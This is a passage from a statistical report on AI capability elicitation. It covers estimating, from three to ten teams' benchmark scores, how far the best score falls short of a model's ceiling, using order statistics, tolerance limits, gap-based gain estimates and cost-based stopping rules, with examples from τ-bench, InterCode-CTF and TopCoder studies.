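### When many teams reach the ceiling

Teams that reach the ceiling can be common when there are only a few options to choose from. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o's score on 15 retail tasks ranged from 40% to 67% depending on the scaffold, which could be switched with one command-line flag. If teams could change nothing else and each picked one of the four scaffolds at random, at least a quarter of them would reach the ceiling.

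If a share p of teams reaches the ceiling exactly, the chance that all n teams miss it is (1 − p)^n, which falls quickly as n grows. For p = 0.3, it is 34% with three teams, 17% with five and 3% with ten.

The expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast. At every score below the ceiling, F is at most 1 − p, so each extra team multiplies the integrand F(s)^n by at most 1 − p. When p = 0.3, each extra team cuts the expected shortfall by at least 30%. Under the power rule, the tenth team cuts it by only 17% even when a = 0.5.

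A tie for the top score suggests that p may be large. If p = 0.3, at least two teams reach the ceiling in 47% of contests with five teams and in 85% of those with ten. A single clear leader among ten scores is therefore evidence against a p this large, while the five scores in the running example are weak evidence either way. Ties can also occur because two teams copied the same harness, or because the test has so few tasks that equal scores are common. If only 2% of teams would make a breakthrough (p = 0.02), all five teams in a contest miss it 90% of the time.

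### Choosing a range of exponents

No single value of the exponent is defensible, so an analyst should pick a range and calculate the results across it. Ideally, the analyst picks the range before seeing the scores, so that nobody can choose an exponent for giving a convenient answer.

The organiser's rules and the teams' plans show which choices are likely to separate the teams. Each smooth setting that matters adds 0.5 to the exponent, unless every team will tune it to its best value. A setting whose best value is at the edge of the allowed range adds 1. Techniques that a team either finds or misses don't fit this count, but the five-technique model gives a rough equivalent. The ranges below are judgements based on the count and the model, not measurements.

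| What is likely to separate the teams | Exponents to try |
|---|---|
| Tuning of one or two settings, with methods that every team knows | 0.5 to 1 |
| Tuning of several settings, or several techniques that about half the teams would find | 1 to 2 |
| Several techniques that few teams would find | 2 to 4, and higher as a check |
| A short menu of options, one of which gives the top score | Use (1 − p)^n with several values of p |

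If the organiser knows little about the teams, 0.5 to 4 is a sensible default range. The analyst should report the result at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, with the same width each time, and repeat the calculation with another plausible width. Averaging the four results would hide how much they differ.

It also helps to report the exponent at which the decision changes. Suppose an evaluator plans a contest with five teams, expects a 40-point range, and wants an expected shortfall of no more than 10 points. The shortfall stays within that limit for exponents up to about 1.4. Two effective choices (a = 1) give an expected shortfall of 6.7 points, and three (a = 1.5) give 11.1. People who disagree about whether five teams are enough can then discuss how many choices separate the teams, and read the teams' code to investigate.

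## What three to ten scores show without assuming a distribution

An analyst who doesn't trust any choice of exponent can still use the order of the scores alone to draw conclusions about how often another team would beat the best score. These conclusions hold for any distribution F.

### The chance that another team does better

Call a team the sole winner if it scores strictly higher than every other team. Among n + 1 teams there is at most one sole winner. If the teams are exchangeable, each has the same probability p of being that winner, so (n + 1) × p is at most 1. A new team beats the best of the first n exactly when it is the sole winner among all n + 1. Therefore

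P(the next team beats the best of n) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

The probability that one more comparable team beats all n earlier scores is at most 1/(n + 1), which is 25% after three teams, 16.7% after five and 9.1% after ten. It equals 1/(n + 1) if ties are impossible, and ties can only lower it. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) gives the matching inequality for ranks in general.

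Now suppose that m more teams enter. Pick one winner from all n + m teams, drawing lots if several tie for the top. Each team has the same chance of being that winner, so the winner is a new team with probability m/(n + m). Whenever at least one new team beats the best of the first n, the winner must be a new team. Therefore

P(at least one of m more teams beats the best of n) ≤ m/(n + m)

After five teams, the chance that at least one of five more beats the best score so far is at most 50%. After ten teams, the chance for five more is at most 33%. The chances equal these limits if there are no ties.

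For independent scores, calculus gives the same answer. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, a review of the mathematics of record-breaking, starts from the probability that the new score is x and all n earlier scores are lower. Adding this up over all x gives the integral of F(x)^n × f(x), where f is the density, or slope, of F. The integral is F^(n+1)/(n + 1) evaluated between F = 0 and F = 1, which is 1/(n + 1) whatever the shape of F.

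The 16.7% for a sixth team is an average over many contests, including those in which the first five teams did unusually well or badly. It is not the probability that a sixth team beats 74. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, show how different the two can be. They drew 59 random numbers from a fixed distribution, the highest being about 45, and then drew another 1,000 sets of 59. On average, a second set has a higher maximum than the first half the time, but only 234 of the 1,000 sets did, because the first set's maximum happened to be high.

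They also prove that if an organiser repeated the five-team contest ten times with new teams, the number of repeats that beat the original best score would be equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10.

An analyst needs a stronger assumption to say that a sixth team has a one in six chance of beating 74 given all five scores. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) studies this assumption, which is that the next team's rank is uniform whatever the earlier scores were. The sixth score would then have a one in six chance of landing below 52, between 52 and 61, or in any other region up to and including the one above 74. This assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about the teams. But if the analyst knew that such teams' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chance of beating 74 would be 26%.

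### How many teams could beat the best score

The draws model supports a statement about the share of all teams of this kind that would beat the best score. Give each team a percentile, F(X), which is the share of teams scoring no higher than it does. Without ties, the percentile of a randomly drawn team is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For n independent teams, the earlier formula for the distribution of the best score then becomes

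P(percentile of the best score ≤ u) = u^n

This is the Beta(n, 1) distribution. Its average is n/(n + 1), so the average share of teams above the best score is 1/(n + 1), which matches the rule for the next team.

To get a 95% confidence statement, set u^n equal to 0.05. In 95% of contests, the best score's percentile is above 0.05^(1/n), and so

share of teams that would beat the best score ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence

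| Teams, n | Chance that the next team beats the best | Chance that at least one of five more does | Share that would beat the best, at most (80% confidence) | The same (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 63% | 42% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% | 28% | 45% |
| 10 | 9% | 33% | 15% | 26% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 8% | 2.7% | just under 5% |

In the running example, the five scores are compatible with nearly half of all such teams beating 74. Ties make the limit more conservative than necessary, but it is still valid.

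The 95% describes how often the method is right over many contests, and an analyst could choose a different level. The same five scores support a limit of 45% with 95% confidence, 28% with 80% confidence, and 13% with 50% confidence. Pál and Makai complain that safety analysts quote one such pair as though it were the only one.

Independence between teams matters more for this formula than for the rule for the next team. Ten teams that share one harness may count as only a few independent teams.

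The American statistician Samuel Wilks introduced the method in 1941. Manufacturers wanted to guarantee the quality of a large batch of parts after measuring only some of them. Wilks showed that the lowest and highest measurements could serve as limits, known as tolerance limits, that contain most of the batch with a known level of confidence, however the measurements are distributed.

Germany's nuclear safety institute brought the formula into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017). Engineers run a computer model of a reactor many times with randomly varied inputs and take the highest output as the limit. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of possible outputs are higher, they need 59 runs, because 0.95^59 is 4.8% while 0.95^58 is 5.1%. Likewise, it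 takes 59 independent teams to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of teams would beat the best score. With ten teams, the confidence is only 40%, as a table in the paper shows.

Their own data came from 21 pieces of radioactive waste, the most active of which measured 157 becquerels per square centimetre. They found no standard distribution that fitted convincingly, but Wilks's formula still let them state with 95% confidence that at most 13.3% of the waste was more active than that.

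Assuming a normal distribution would often have been worse. One simulation drew ten measurements from a lopsided distribution and used a normal curve to estimate what share of values lay above a threshold. The true share was 5%, and the estimate was too low in 68% of samples. With thirty measurements, it was too low in 71%, because more data does not correct a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape.

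A disadvantage of not assuming a distribution is that the limit for the share of teams above 74 would be the same whether the other four teams had scored 73 or 10. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof by Herbert Robbins that tolerance limits valid for every distribution can only be order statistics, and notes that such limits cannot use all the information in a sample.

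An analyst can apply the method to a lower-ranked score, for example if the best score looks suspicious. With five teams, the second-best score's percentile is u or less with probability 5u⁴ − 4u⁵. Setting this to 0.05 gives u ≈ 0.34, so the analyst can be 95% confident that at most 66% of teams would beat the second-best score of 70. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that in small samples it often produces limits more extreme than necessary, because the analyst must choose a whole-number rank. An analyst needs at least 59 teams to be 95% confident that at most 5% of teams would beat the best score.

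### Why the size of the shortfall stays unknown

Suppose that 5% of teams know a technique that adds 20 points to a model's score. The chance that every team misses it is 60% with ten independent teams (0.95^10), 77% with five and 86% with three. When every team misses it, the scores are the same as they would be if the technique did not exist.

Five such scores should therefore barely change an analyst's mind. An analyst who started with a 50% probability that the technique existed should lower it to 44% after seeing five teams without it, and to 37% after ten. These figures are the same whether the technique is worth 5 points or 25, because a team that lacks the technique gives no information about its value.

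The problem affects every method that makes no assumption about F. Suppose a rule takes five scores and returns an upper limit for the ceiling that is right in at least 95% of contests, whatever F is. If F changes slightly, so that a tiny share e of teams scores 100, the ceiling becomes 100 and any lower limit is wrong. But the probability that none of the five teams belongs to that share is (1 − e)^5, which is almost 1, and the rule then returns the same limits as before. To be right 95% of the time after the change, it must have returned 100 about 95% of the time before it. Such a rule is useless, since the analyst already knew that nobody could score more than 100.

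An example from Pál and Makai shows that a correct limit on the share of states worse than the worst one found doesn't tell us how much worse they are. They imagined a device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of them unsafe, and gave each state a risk from 0 (safe) to 1. They then tested 59 states at random and repeated the test 100 times. In 55 of the repeats, they found no unsafe state. In each of those 55, it was true that at most 5% of states were worse than the worst one found, since only 1% were, but the worst state in the device had a risk of 0.5. Even when they tested 458 states at a time, only 27 of 100 repeats found that state.

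### Confidence bands for the best of k tries

The score that the best of k teams would typically reach is a more modest quantity to estimate than the ceiling. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie and colleagues bound this score for random hyperparameter search, again without assuming a shape for F. They draw a confidence band around the whole tuning curve, which plots the typical best score against k.

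The method starts with the percentiles of all n observed scores in the score distribution F. The percentile of the i-th lowest score follows a Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, which is Beta(n, 1) for the best score. For each score, the method takes an interval that contains most of this Beta distribution. It then widens or narrows all the intervals together until, in the desired share of simulated samples, every interval contains its percentile. The simulations can use uniform random numbers because the percentiles are uniform for any continuous F.

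Since F never decreases, limits on F at the observed scores also limit it between them. Lourie and colleagues raise these limits to the power k to get limits on the distribution of the best of k tries. They then read off the median, the score at which that distribution passes 50%.

Older bands for F, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, have the same width everywhere. They are therefore needlessly wide near the top, where the percentile of the best score is fairly predictable and where accuracy matters most for the best of k. But they remain valid for discrete scores, which is useful because test scores are often tied. Lourie and colleagues' proof that their own bands are exact covers only continuous scores.

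The lower limit on F stops rising at the highest observed score, because there are no data above it. Suppose it stops at 0.8. For the best of k = 3, the lower limit is 0.8^3 = 0.51, so the median best of three is no higher than the best score already seen. For k = 4, it is 0.8^4 = 0.41, which is below 50%, so the upper limit for the median jumps to the top of the scale.

Lourie and colleagues measured where this jump happens when tuning DeBERTaV3. At 80% confidence, they needed about 6.25 × k samples to bound the median best score of k tries. By that ratio, scores from ten teams can bound the median best score of only one or two teams, and scores from five teams can hardly bound even the median score of a single team.

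An analyst who needs only an upper limit, and only for one value of k, can do somewhat better. With five teams, we can be 80% confident that the best score is at or above the 72nd percentile of team scores, since 0.2^(1/5) is about 0.72. Because 0.72 squared is 0.52, which is more than half, the median best of two new teams is then at most 74, the best of the five scores. For three new teams, this method gives no upper limit below 100. With ten teams, the best score is an upper limit on the median best of four new teams at the same confidence.

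The bootstrap, a common technique that estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples with replacement from the observed data, fails here because no such sample can contain a score that nobody achieved. If we resample the running example, the best score is exactly 74 in 67% of the samples and lower in the rest. A bootstrap interval for the ceiling therefore can't extend above 74, even though the ceiling is almost certainly higher. Lourie and colleagues tested nominal 95% bootstrap bands on simulated searches of 50 tries. The bands contained the true value about as often as they should for small k, but far less often as k grew.

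Single estimates without bands can mislead just as badly. In one sample of 25 tries per model, one type of text classifier overtook another after 13 or 20 tries, depending on the estimation method, but in a second sample of the same size it never overtook the other.

### When the teams are not exchangeable

All these results assume that the next team is like the earlier ones. But elicitation methods improve, so a team that starts next year will probably have better tools and more published advice than one working today.

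Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, study how often records occur when each new entry is higher on average than the last by a constant amount. If teams are exchangeable, a sixth team has a 17% chance of beating the first five. In the paper's model, with each team's score spread evenly over a 40-point range, that chance rises to 24% if each team averages 1 point more than the one before, and to 30% if each averages 2 points more.

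The error grows with the number of teams, because the chance of a new best no longer falls towards zero. Franke and colleagues give an exact formula for this chance when scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With a standard deviation of 8 points and a gain of 1 point per team, a sixtieth team would beat the first 59 about 15% of the time, compared with 1.7% if there were no gain. The 59-team figure is therefore no guarantee about later teams.

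If the teams worked one after another, the order of their scores is a partial check on whether the teams are exchangeable. If they are, all orders are equally likely, so five scores arrive in rising order only once in 120 contests. If the scores 52, 61, 66, 70 and 74 arrived in that order, an analyst should suspect that methods were improving. With three teams, a rising order occurs once in six contests, so it is very weak evidence. With ten teams, it is better to count how many times a new team took the lead, including the first team. For exchangeable teams the average is 2.9, and a count of six or more occurs in only 2% of contests.

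Copying can produce the same pattern. A team that reads the leader's code can start from the leading score and improve on it, so its chance of winning is far above 1/(n + 1). Organisers can prevent this by keeping all scores and methods secret until every team has submitted.

Entrants also select themselves. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe recruiting AI teams for a capture-the-flag contest, in which competitors exploit deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden strings called flags. They invited nine startups that specialise in AI hacking, and none accepted. One of the three researchers they invited took part, as did one of the two leading AI companies. Another startup and three individuals asked to join without an invitation.

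Petrov and Volkov suspect that the absent startups already had customers or other ways to prove their skill, and so had little to gain from a public ranking. The contest's scores are weak evidence of how such firms would perform. If a government later paid one of them to test the same model, the firm's score would not be a sixth draw from the same distribution, and its chance of beating the contest's best score could be well above or below one in six.

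Teams can differ in effort and still be exchangeable, as long as nobody knows beforehand which team will put in more. One entrant in that contest spent about 500 hours developing its agent, and another spent 17. An analyst who knows that the next team plans to spend 500 hours should not treat it as exchangeable with the others.

### The case of InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school level, shows how far a later team can raise a published score. Its creators reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of the tasks. Google DeepMind then reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and another research group reached 72 of 100 with specially designed interactive tools. In late 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues solved 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They had left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources no longer available.

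Turtayev and colleagues' best agent used OpenAI's o1-preview to plan and GPT-4o to do the rest. With GPT-4o alone, it solved 92% of the tasks. Petrov and Volkov cite this as a rise from 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation, but the 40% was GPT-4's score. Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in the original harness, which makes a fairer comparison. There it solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten attempts. In their own harness, it solved 79 with five attempts.

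Most of the gain came from a technique called ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each command. ReAct was already public when InterCode-CTF appeared, so the earlier teams could have elicited this ability.

The researchers could not rule out that some of the answers were in GPT-4o's training data. When they asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those looked easy to guess. But nine is small compared with the 53-task gap between the lowest and highest GPT-4o results, and a model that had memorised answers could have used them in either harness.

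If we ignore the differences in models and tasks and treat the four results as exchangeable, the fourth had a 25% chance of setting a new best. A new best was therefore not very surprising, but the earlier scores of 40%, 30% and 72% gave no indication that it would be 95%. The 25% figure does not really apply, though, because Turtayev and colleagues had read the earlier papers and set out to improve on them.

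## Estimating the gain from one more team and deciding how many to commission

Someone paying for a sixth team needs to know how many points it would add, as well as how likely it is to beat the other five. The two highest scores are enough for a rough estimate of the points added, whatever the shape of F.

### What the gap between the best two scores reveals

Take n exchangeable teams and remove one at random. The remaining n − 1 teams form a contest of the same kind with one team fewer, so the average drop in the best score equals the expected gain from the nth team. With probability 1/n, the removed team was the best, and the best score drops by the top-two gap. Otherwise it stays the same. Therefore

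expected gain from the nth team = (expected top-two gap)/n

Ties cause no trouble. If two teams share the top score, the gap is zero, and removing either one leaves the best score unchanged.

In the running example, the gap is 74 − 70 = 4 points, so the estimate is 4/5 = 0.8 points. Strictly, this estimates the average contribution of a fifth team, and a sixth team adds no more than that on average. Suppose a new team joins five others. If one of the five were removed, the best score among the rest would be the same or lower, so the new team would raise it by at least as much. Since the teams are exchangeable, the new team's average gain over four others is the fifth team's expected gain, and its average gain over five is the sixth team's. Expected gains therefore never rise as n grows, and gap/n on average overestimates what the next team adds.

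The power rule lets us calculate the size of the overestimate. The next team's expected gain is an/(a(n + 1) + 1) times the nth team's. With five teams, that fraction is 63% for a = 0.5, 71% for a = 1, 77% for a = 2 and 80% for a = 4. If the fifth team's estimated gain is 0.8 points, the sixth team's is 0.5 to 0.64 points for these values of a.

Because the expected gain never rises from one team to the next, m more teams add, on average, at most m times the nth team's expected gain. By this estimate, five more teams would add at most 4 points on average. This limit grows with m, so it does not bound the distance to the ceiling.

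### How noisy the estimate is

An estimate from two scores varies a great deal from one contest to the next. If five teams' scores are spread evenly over a 40-point range, the true expected gain from the fifth team is 1.33 points, and the estimate, gap/5, has a standard deviation of 1.13 points. The estimate is below 0.17 points in one contest in ten and above 2.95 points in another one in ten.

With more teams, the gain from adding another shrinks, but the estimate of that gain gets no more precise relative to its size, because the calculation still uses only two scores. The standard deviation is 85% of the mean with five teams and 91% with ten.

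An observed gap of 4 points is compatible with a wide range of average gaps. If the gap follows an exponential distribution, a common approximation when scores have a light upper tail, an 80% confidence interval for the average gap runs from 1.7 to 38 points. The fifth team's expected gain is then between 0.35 and 7.6 points. The upper limits are implausible when all five scores lie within 22 points of each other, but we cannot rule them out from the gap alone. If two teams had tied at 74, the estimate would have been zero, but the tie would not have shown that a sixth team is worthless.

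### Averaging over smaller groups of teams

The other scores help to estimate how well a smaller contest would have done. To estimate the expected best of k teams from n scores, one can take the best score in every possible group of k teams and average the results. Each group is equivalent to a contest with k teams, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many contests.

Five scores form ten groups of three. The score of 74 is the best in six of them, 70 in three and 66 in one, so the estimate is (6 × 74 + 3 × 70 + 66)/10 = 72.0. In general, the jth lowest of n scores is the best in C(j − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) groups of k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

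| Teams, k | Expected best, averaged over groups | Gain from the kth team | Expected best, drawing with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6 | – | 64.6 |
| 2 | 69.9 | 5.3 | 68.8 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 2.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 73.2 | 1.2 | 71.7 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 0.8 | 72.3 |

The final gain of 0.8 is gap/n again. Each earlier gain is the average of gap/k over all groups of k teams.

The last column uses an older method from research on hyperparameter search. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should report the expected best score for each size of search, since a model can look better just because someone searched longer. They estimated that recently published results needed anywhere from hours to weeks of computation to reach a given accuracy. Their formula treats the observed scores as the whole distribution F, which is equivalent to drawing k scores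 with replacement, so the same weak score can appear several times in one group.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average for any k above 1, and gave the average over groups as an unbiased alternative. In one of their simulations, with 25 tries per model, the older method ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order for searches of 20 to 25 tries. By k = 20, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true expected best only about 70% of the time.

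An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one if it varies more. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared three estimators in 10,000 simulations, and one of the two biased estimators had the lowest mean squared error. An analyst comparing two AI models might therefore prefer a biased estimator. For estimating the gain from one more team, the average over groups has the advantage that its last step is exactly gap/n.

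### Why the curve always flattens

The curve of expected best score against k rises steeply at first and then levels off at 74. Averaging over groups would produce this shape from any set of scores, so the leveling off is not evidence that the teams have nearly exhausted what the model can do. A group drawn at random from five fixed scores is a set of exchangeable draws, so by the earlier argument the gain from each added team cannot increase as k grows. The curve ends at 74 because there is only one group at k = 5, and its best score is 74.

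The curve therefore flattens even when there is no ceiling. In the earlier comparison, the average gain falls from 4.5 points for the second team to 1.1 for the fifth with normal scores, and from 4.6 to 0.9 with uniform scores.

Drawing with replacement lets an analyst extend the curve beyond five teams, but this makes the problem worse. The estimate for six teams is 72.7, which is below the best observed score of 74, and the estimates for larger numbers approach 74 but never exceed it.

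### Planning before any scores exist

An organiser who has to fix a budget in advance does not yet have a gap to measure. But if earlier contests suggest a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for team scores, these still set an upper limit on the expected best score, whatever the distribution.

Let Q(u) be the score at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The mean is the integral of Q(u). The percentile of the best of n independent scores has density nu^(n−1), so the expected best is the integral of Q(u) × nu^(n−1). Subtracting one from the other gives

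expected best − μ = ∫ (Q(u) − μ)(nu^(n−1) − 1) du, from 0 to 1

The extra μ inside the first bracket changes nothing, because the second bracket integrates to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two integrals of squares. The first of these is σ². The second is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which simplifies to (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Hence

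expected best ≤ μ + σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1)

This is the Hartley–David–Gumbel bound, which appeared in 1954 in both *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation* (Hartley and David) and *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range* (Gumbel). *Improving the Hartley-David-Gumbel bound for the mean of extreme order statistics* (Balakrishnan, 1990) gives a simple way to tighten it.

The upper bound on the expected best score is 0.89 standard deviations above the mean for three teams, 1.33 for five and 2.06 for ten. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is 0.85, 1.16 and 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the bound is close for three teams and loose for ten. With a mean of 65 points and a standard deviation of 8, the expected best score is at most 72.2 points for three teams, 75.7 for five and 81.5 for ten.

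Only a very lopsided distribution reaches the bound. With five teams and the same mean and standard deviation, half of all teams would have to score between 59 and 61, and the ceiling would have to be 89.

The same steps limit the expected gain from the nth team to

σ × √((n − 1)/((2n − 1)(2n − 3)))

For a sixth team, this is 0.22 standard deviations, or 1.8 points if σ is 8. A planner who would pay for a sixth team only if it added at least 2 points on average can decide against it before the contest starts.

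The weak point of the calculation is σ, which has to describe all teams of this kind, including those with rare techniques. Suppose σ would be 8 if no team knew a certain technique, but 5% of teams know it and gain 20 points from it. The true σ is then 9.1, but a small pilot contest will probably miss those teams and give a lower estimate.

### When to stop

Write c for the cost of a team and v for what one extra point in the best score is worth to the organiser. Another team is worth its cost if

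expected gain > c/v

The expected gain never rises from one team to the next, so if one team fails this test, every later team fails it too. The organiser can therefore consider one team at a time.

Suppose a team costs $30,000 and a point is worth $50,000, so a new team must add at least c/v = 0.6 points to be worth its cost. The decision to commission a sixth team in the running example is then close. The estimate gap/n is 0.8 points, but correcting for the overestimate lowers it to between 0.5 and 0.64, and the noise in the estimate is far larger than the difference between that range and 0.6.

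Before any scores exist, the organiser can apply the rule to several possible tail exponents. The next table shows the results for a 40-point range and the same costs.

| Tail exponent a | Teams to commission | Expected gain from one more | Expected shortfall when stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.56 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.54 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.57 | 21.2 |

The recommended number of teams varies much less than the shortfall does. The recommended number falls slightly between a = 2 and a = 4, because when near-ceiling teams are very rare, each extra team is unlikely to get much closer. An organiser may be right to stop because another team isn't worth the cost, even if the best result is still 21 points below the ceiling. Reports should therefore give the recommended number of teams and the shortfall separately.

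If teams work one after another, the organiser can also use the scores so far to decide whether to commission another. If the score distribution F is known and the best score so far is b, the expected gain from one more team is the integral of 1 − F(s) from b to the ceiling. For scores spread evenly from 42 to 82, this is (82 − b)²/80, which falls below 0.6 when b passes 75.1. The organiser should stop at the first score above 75.1, regardless of how many teams have already worked.

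When F is unknown, it is risky to recompute gap/n after each team and stop once it drops below c/v, because the top two scores are sometimes close by chance. With the same uniform distribution and c/v at 0.6, gap/n is below c/v after three teams in 13% of contests, although a fourth team adds 2 points on average. An organiser can reduce the risk of stopping too early by setting a minimum number of teams in advance and commissioning further teams in batches.

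### Small averages that hide large gains

An expected gain of 1 point could mean a 20% chance of gaining 5 points or a 2% chance of gaining 50. The stopping rule doesn't distinguish between these, but the difference may matter to an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities.

In the earlier example, 5% of teams know a technique that adds 20 points. If the first five teams all lack it, a sixth team that has it but is otherwise like them would score 72, 81, 86, 90 or 94, and would raise the best score by 11 points on average. Because 5% of teams know the technique, it adds about half a point to the sixth team's expected gain. The gap between the top two scores, 70 and 74, does not reflect this half point.

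Gap/n remains a correct estimate, on average over many contests, of the gain from the nth team, because its underestimates and overestimates cancel out. In 77% of contests with five teams, no team knows the technique and the estimate tends to be too low. In another 20%, exactly one team knows it, and the gap is often so large that the estimate is far too high.

If the decision depends on a threshold, the organiser should replace the expected gain with the chance of crossing it. Suppose a score of 85 would trigger stricter safeguards, and failing to discover such a score would cost $2 million. In the example, a sixth team has a 5% chance of knowing the technique and, if it does, a 60% chance of scoring above 85. The team therefore has a 3% chance of crossing the threshold, which is worth $60,000, twice what the team costs. The 5% is an assumption, and five scores are too few to test it well,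 but the organiser can ask specialists how likely such a technique is to exist.

### What research on contests has found

Companies that test several product designs and launch the best one face the same decision. Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, modelled each design's profit as a draw from an extreme-value distribution and weighed the expected profit of the best design against the cost of testing. In their model, how cheaper tests affect the number of designs tested and total spending depends on the shape of the upper tail and on the ratio of the distribution's scale to the cost of a test.

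The shape of the upper tail determines how many more teams a lower price justifies. If the tail is exponential, the expected gap between the best and second-best teams is the same for any number of teams, and the nth team adds that gap divided by n to the expected best result. Halving the price of a team then doubles the number worth commissioning and leaves total spending unchanged. With a ceiling and a = 1, gains shrink roughly as 1/n², so halving the price justifies only about 41% more teams, and total spending falls by about 29%.

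These models assume that adding a team leaves the others' scores unchanged. In a contest for a prize, however, each new rival lowers everyone's chance of winning and may discourage effort. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) measured both effects with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their solutions. TopCoder split several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20, and people competed mainly within their own room.

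The researchers could therefore compare rooms that worked on the same problem with different numbers of competitors. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of room and problem from 2001 to 2007. Almost all rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors, and the number varied largely because some people signed up but did not appear. They also adjusted for differences in competitors' past ratings.

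Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a typical level of about 283. The 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points, but the best score fell by only 0.9 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that weaker effort roughly cancelled the benefit of more draws.

The balance depended on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry or sorting, and usually had a standard solution method. On these, each added competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several fields, where it was less clear which approach would work, each added competitor raised the best score by about 2.2 points. That figure is the sum of two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1, so it is quite uncertain.

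Elicitation probably resembles the problems that combine several fields, since nobody knows beforehand which harness or technique will work best. But the TopCoder results come from individuals working for 75 minutes against at least a dozen rivals, so they are weak evidence about how much better five teams would do than three when each team works for weeks.

Adding rivals may also affect the effort of the most skilled contestants differently. In a later study of 755 contests with 2,775 contestants, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that most people did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. This matters for elicitation because the best score usually comes from a highly skilled team.

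An organiser can avoid much of the incentive problem by paying each team a fee instead of offering one prize. Commissioning a sixth team after the first five have submitted also does not change the first five's effort, unless they expected it. The gap/n identity describes these cases better than it describes an open contest that advertises for more entrants.

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) compares testing designs all at once with testing them one by one. Sequential testing requires fewer tests because people learn from each result, but it takes longer to finish. Similarly, an organiser who shares earlier elicitation teams' methods with later teams may get a higher best score for the same money. The later teams are then no longer exchangeable with the earlier ones, so gap/n does not apply to them.

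Whether to publish scores during a contest is a similar choice. Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026) modelled a contest in which entrants learn their rivals' exact performance, only their rank, or nothing. With a large prize, entrants invest most when they learn nothing. As the prize shrinks, they invest most when they learn ranks, and then when they learn exact performance. A laboratory experiment supported the theory, but participants also behaved in an unexpected way that could overturn its advice on what to reveal. Secrecy also keeps the teams independent, which helps an organiser who plans to analyse the scores statistically.

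## Estimating the distance to the ceiling from three to ten scores

Besides using the expected gain, an analyst can estimate the distance to the ceiling from the gap between the top two scores, but only after choosing a tail exponent.

### From the top-two gap to the shortfall

Write Sₙ for the expected shortfall with n teams. Under the power rule, the nth team multiplies the expected shortfall by n/(n + 1/a), so Sₙ₋₁ = Sₙ × (1 + 1/(an)). The expected gain from the nth team is therefore

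Sₙ₋₁ − Sₙ = Sₙ/(an)

By the earlier identity, this gain also equals the expected top-two gap divided by n. Setting the two expressions equal, n cancels:

expected shortfall = a × expected top-two gap

In the running example, the gap is 4 points, so the estimated shortfall is 2, 4, 8 or 16 points for an exponent of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. This puts the ceiling at 76, 78, 82 or 90.

The power rule only has to hold above the second-best score, because once we know that score, the best team is like a single team drawn at random from all those that would beat it. Let r be the best team's distance from the ceiling divided by the second-best team's distance. Under the power rule, r is x or less with probability x^a, and its average is a/(a + 1). On average, the shortfall therefore makes up a/(a + 1) of the distance from the second-best score to the ceiling, and the gap between the top two scores makes up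 the remaining 1/(a + 1). This means the average shortfall is a times the average gap, however the weaker teams scored.

With a = 1, the estimated ceiling is the best score plus the gap between the two best scores. Robson and Whitlock published this estimate in 1964, and seismologists use it to estimate the largest earthquake that a region can produce. Kijko and Singh (2011) review the methods for doing so and consider this one suitable for quick results from limited or doubtful data.

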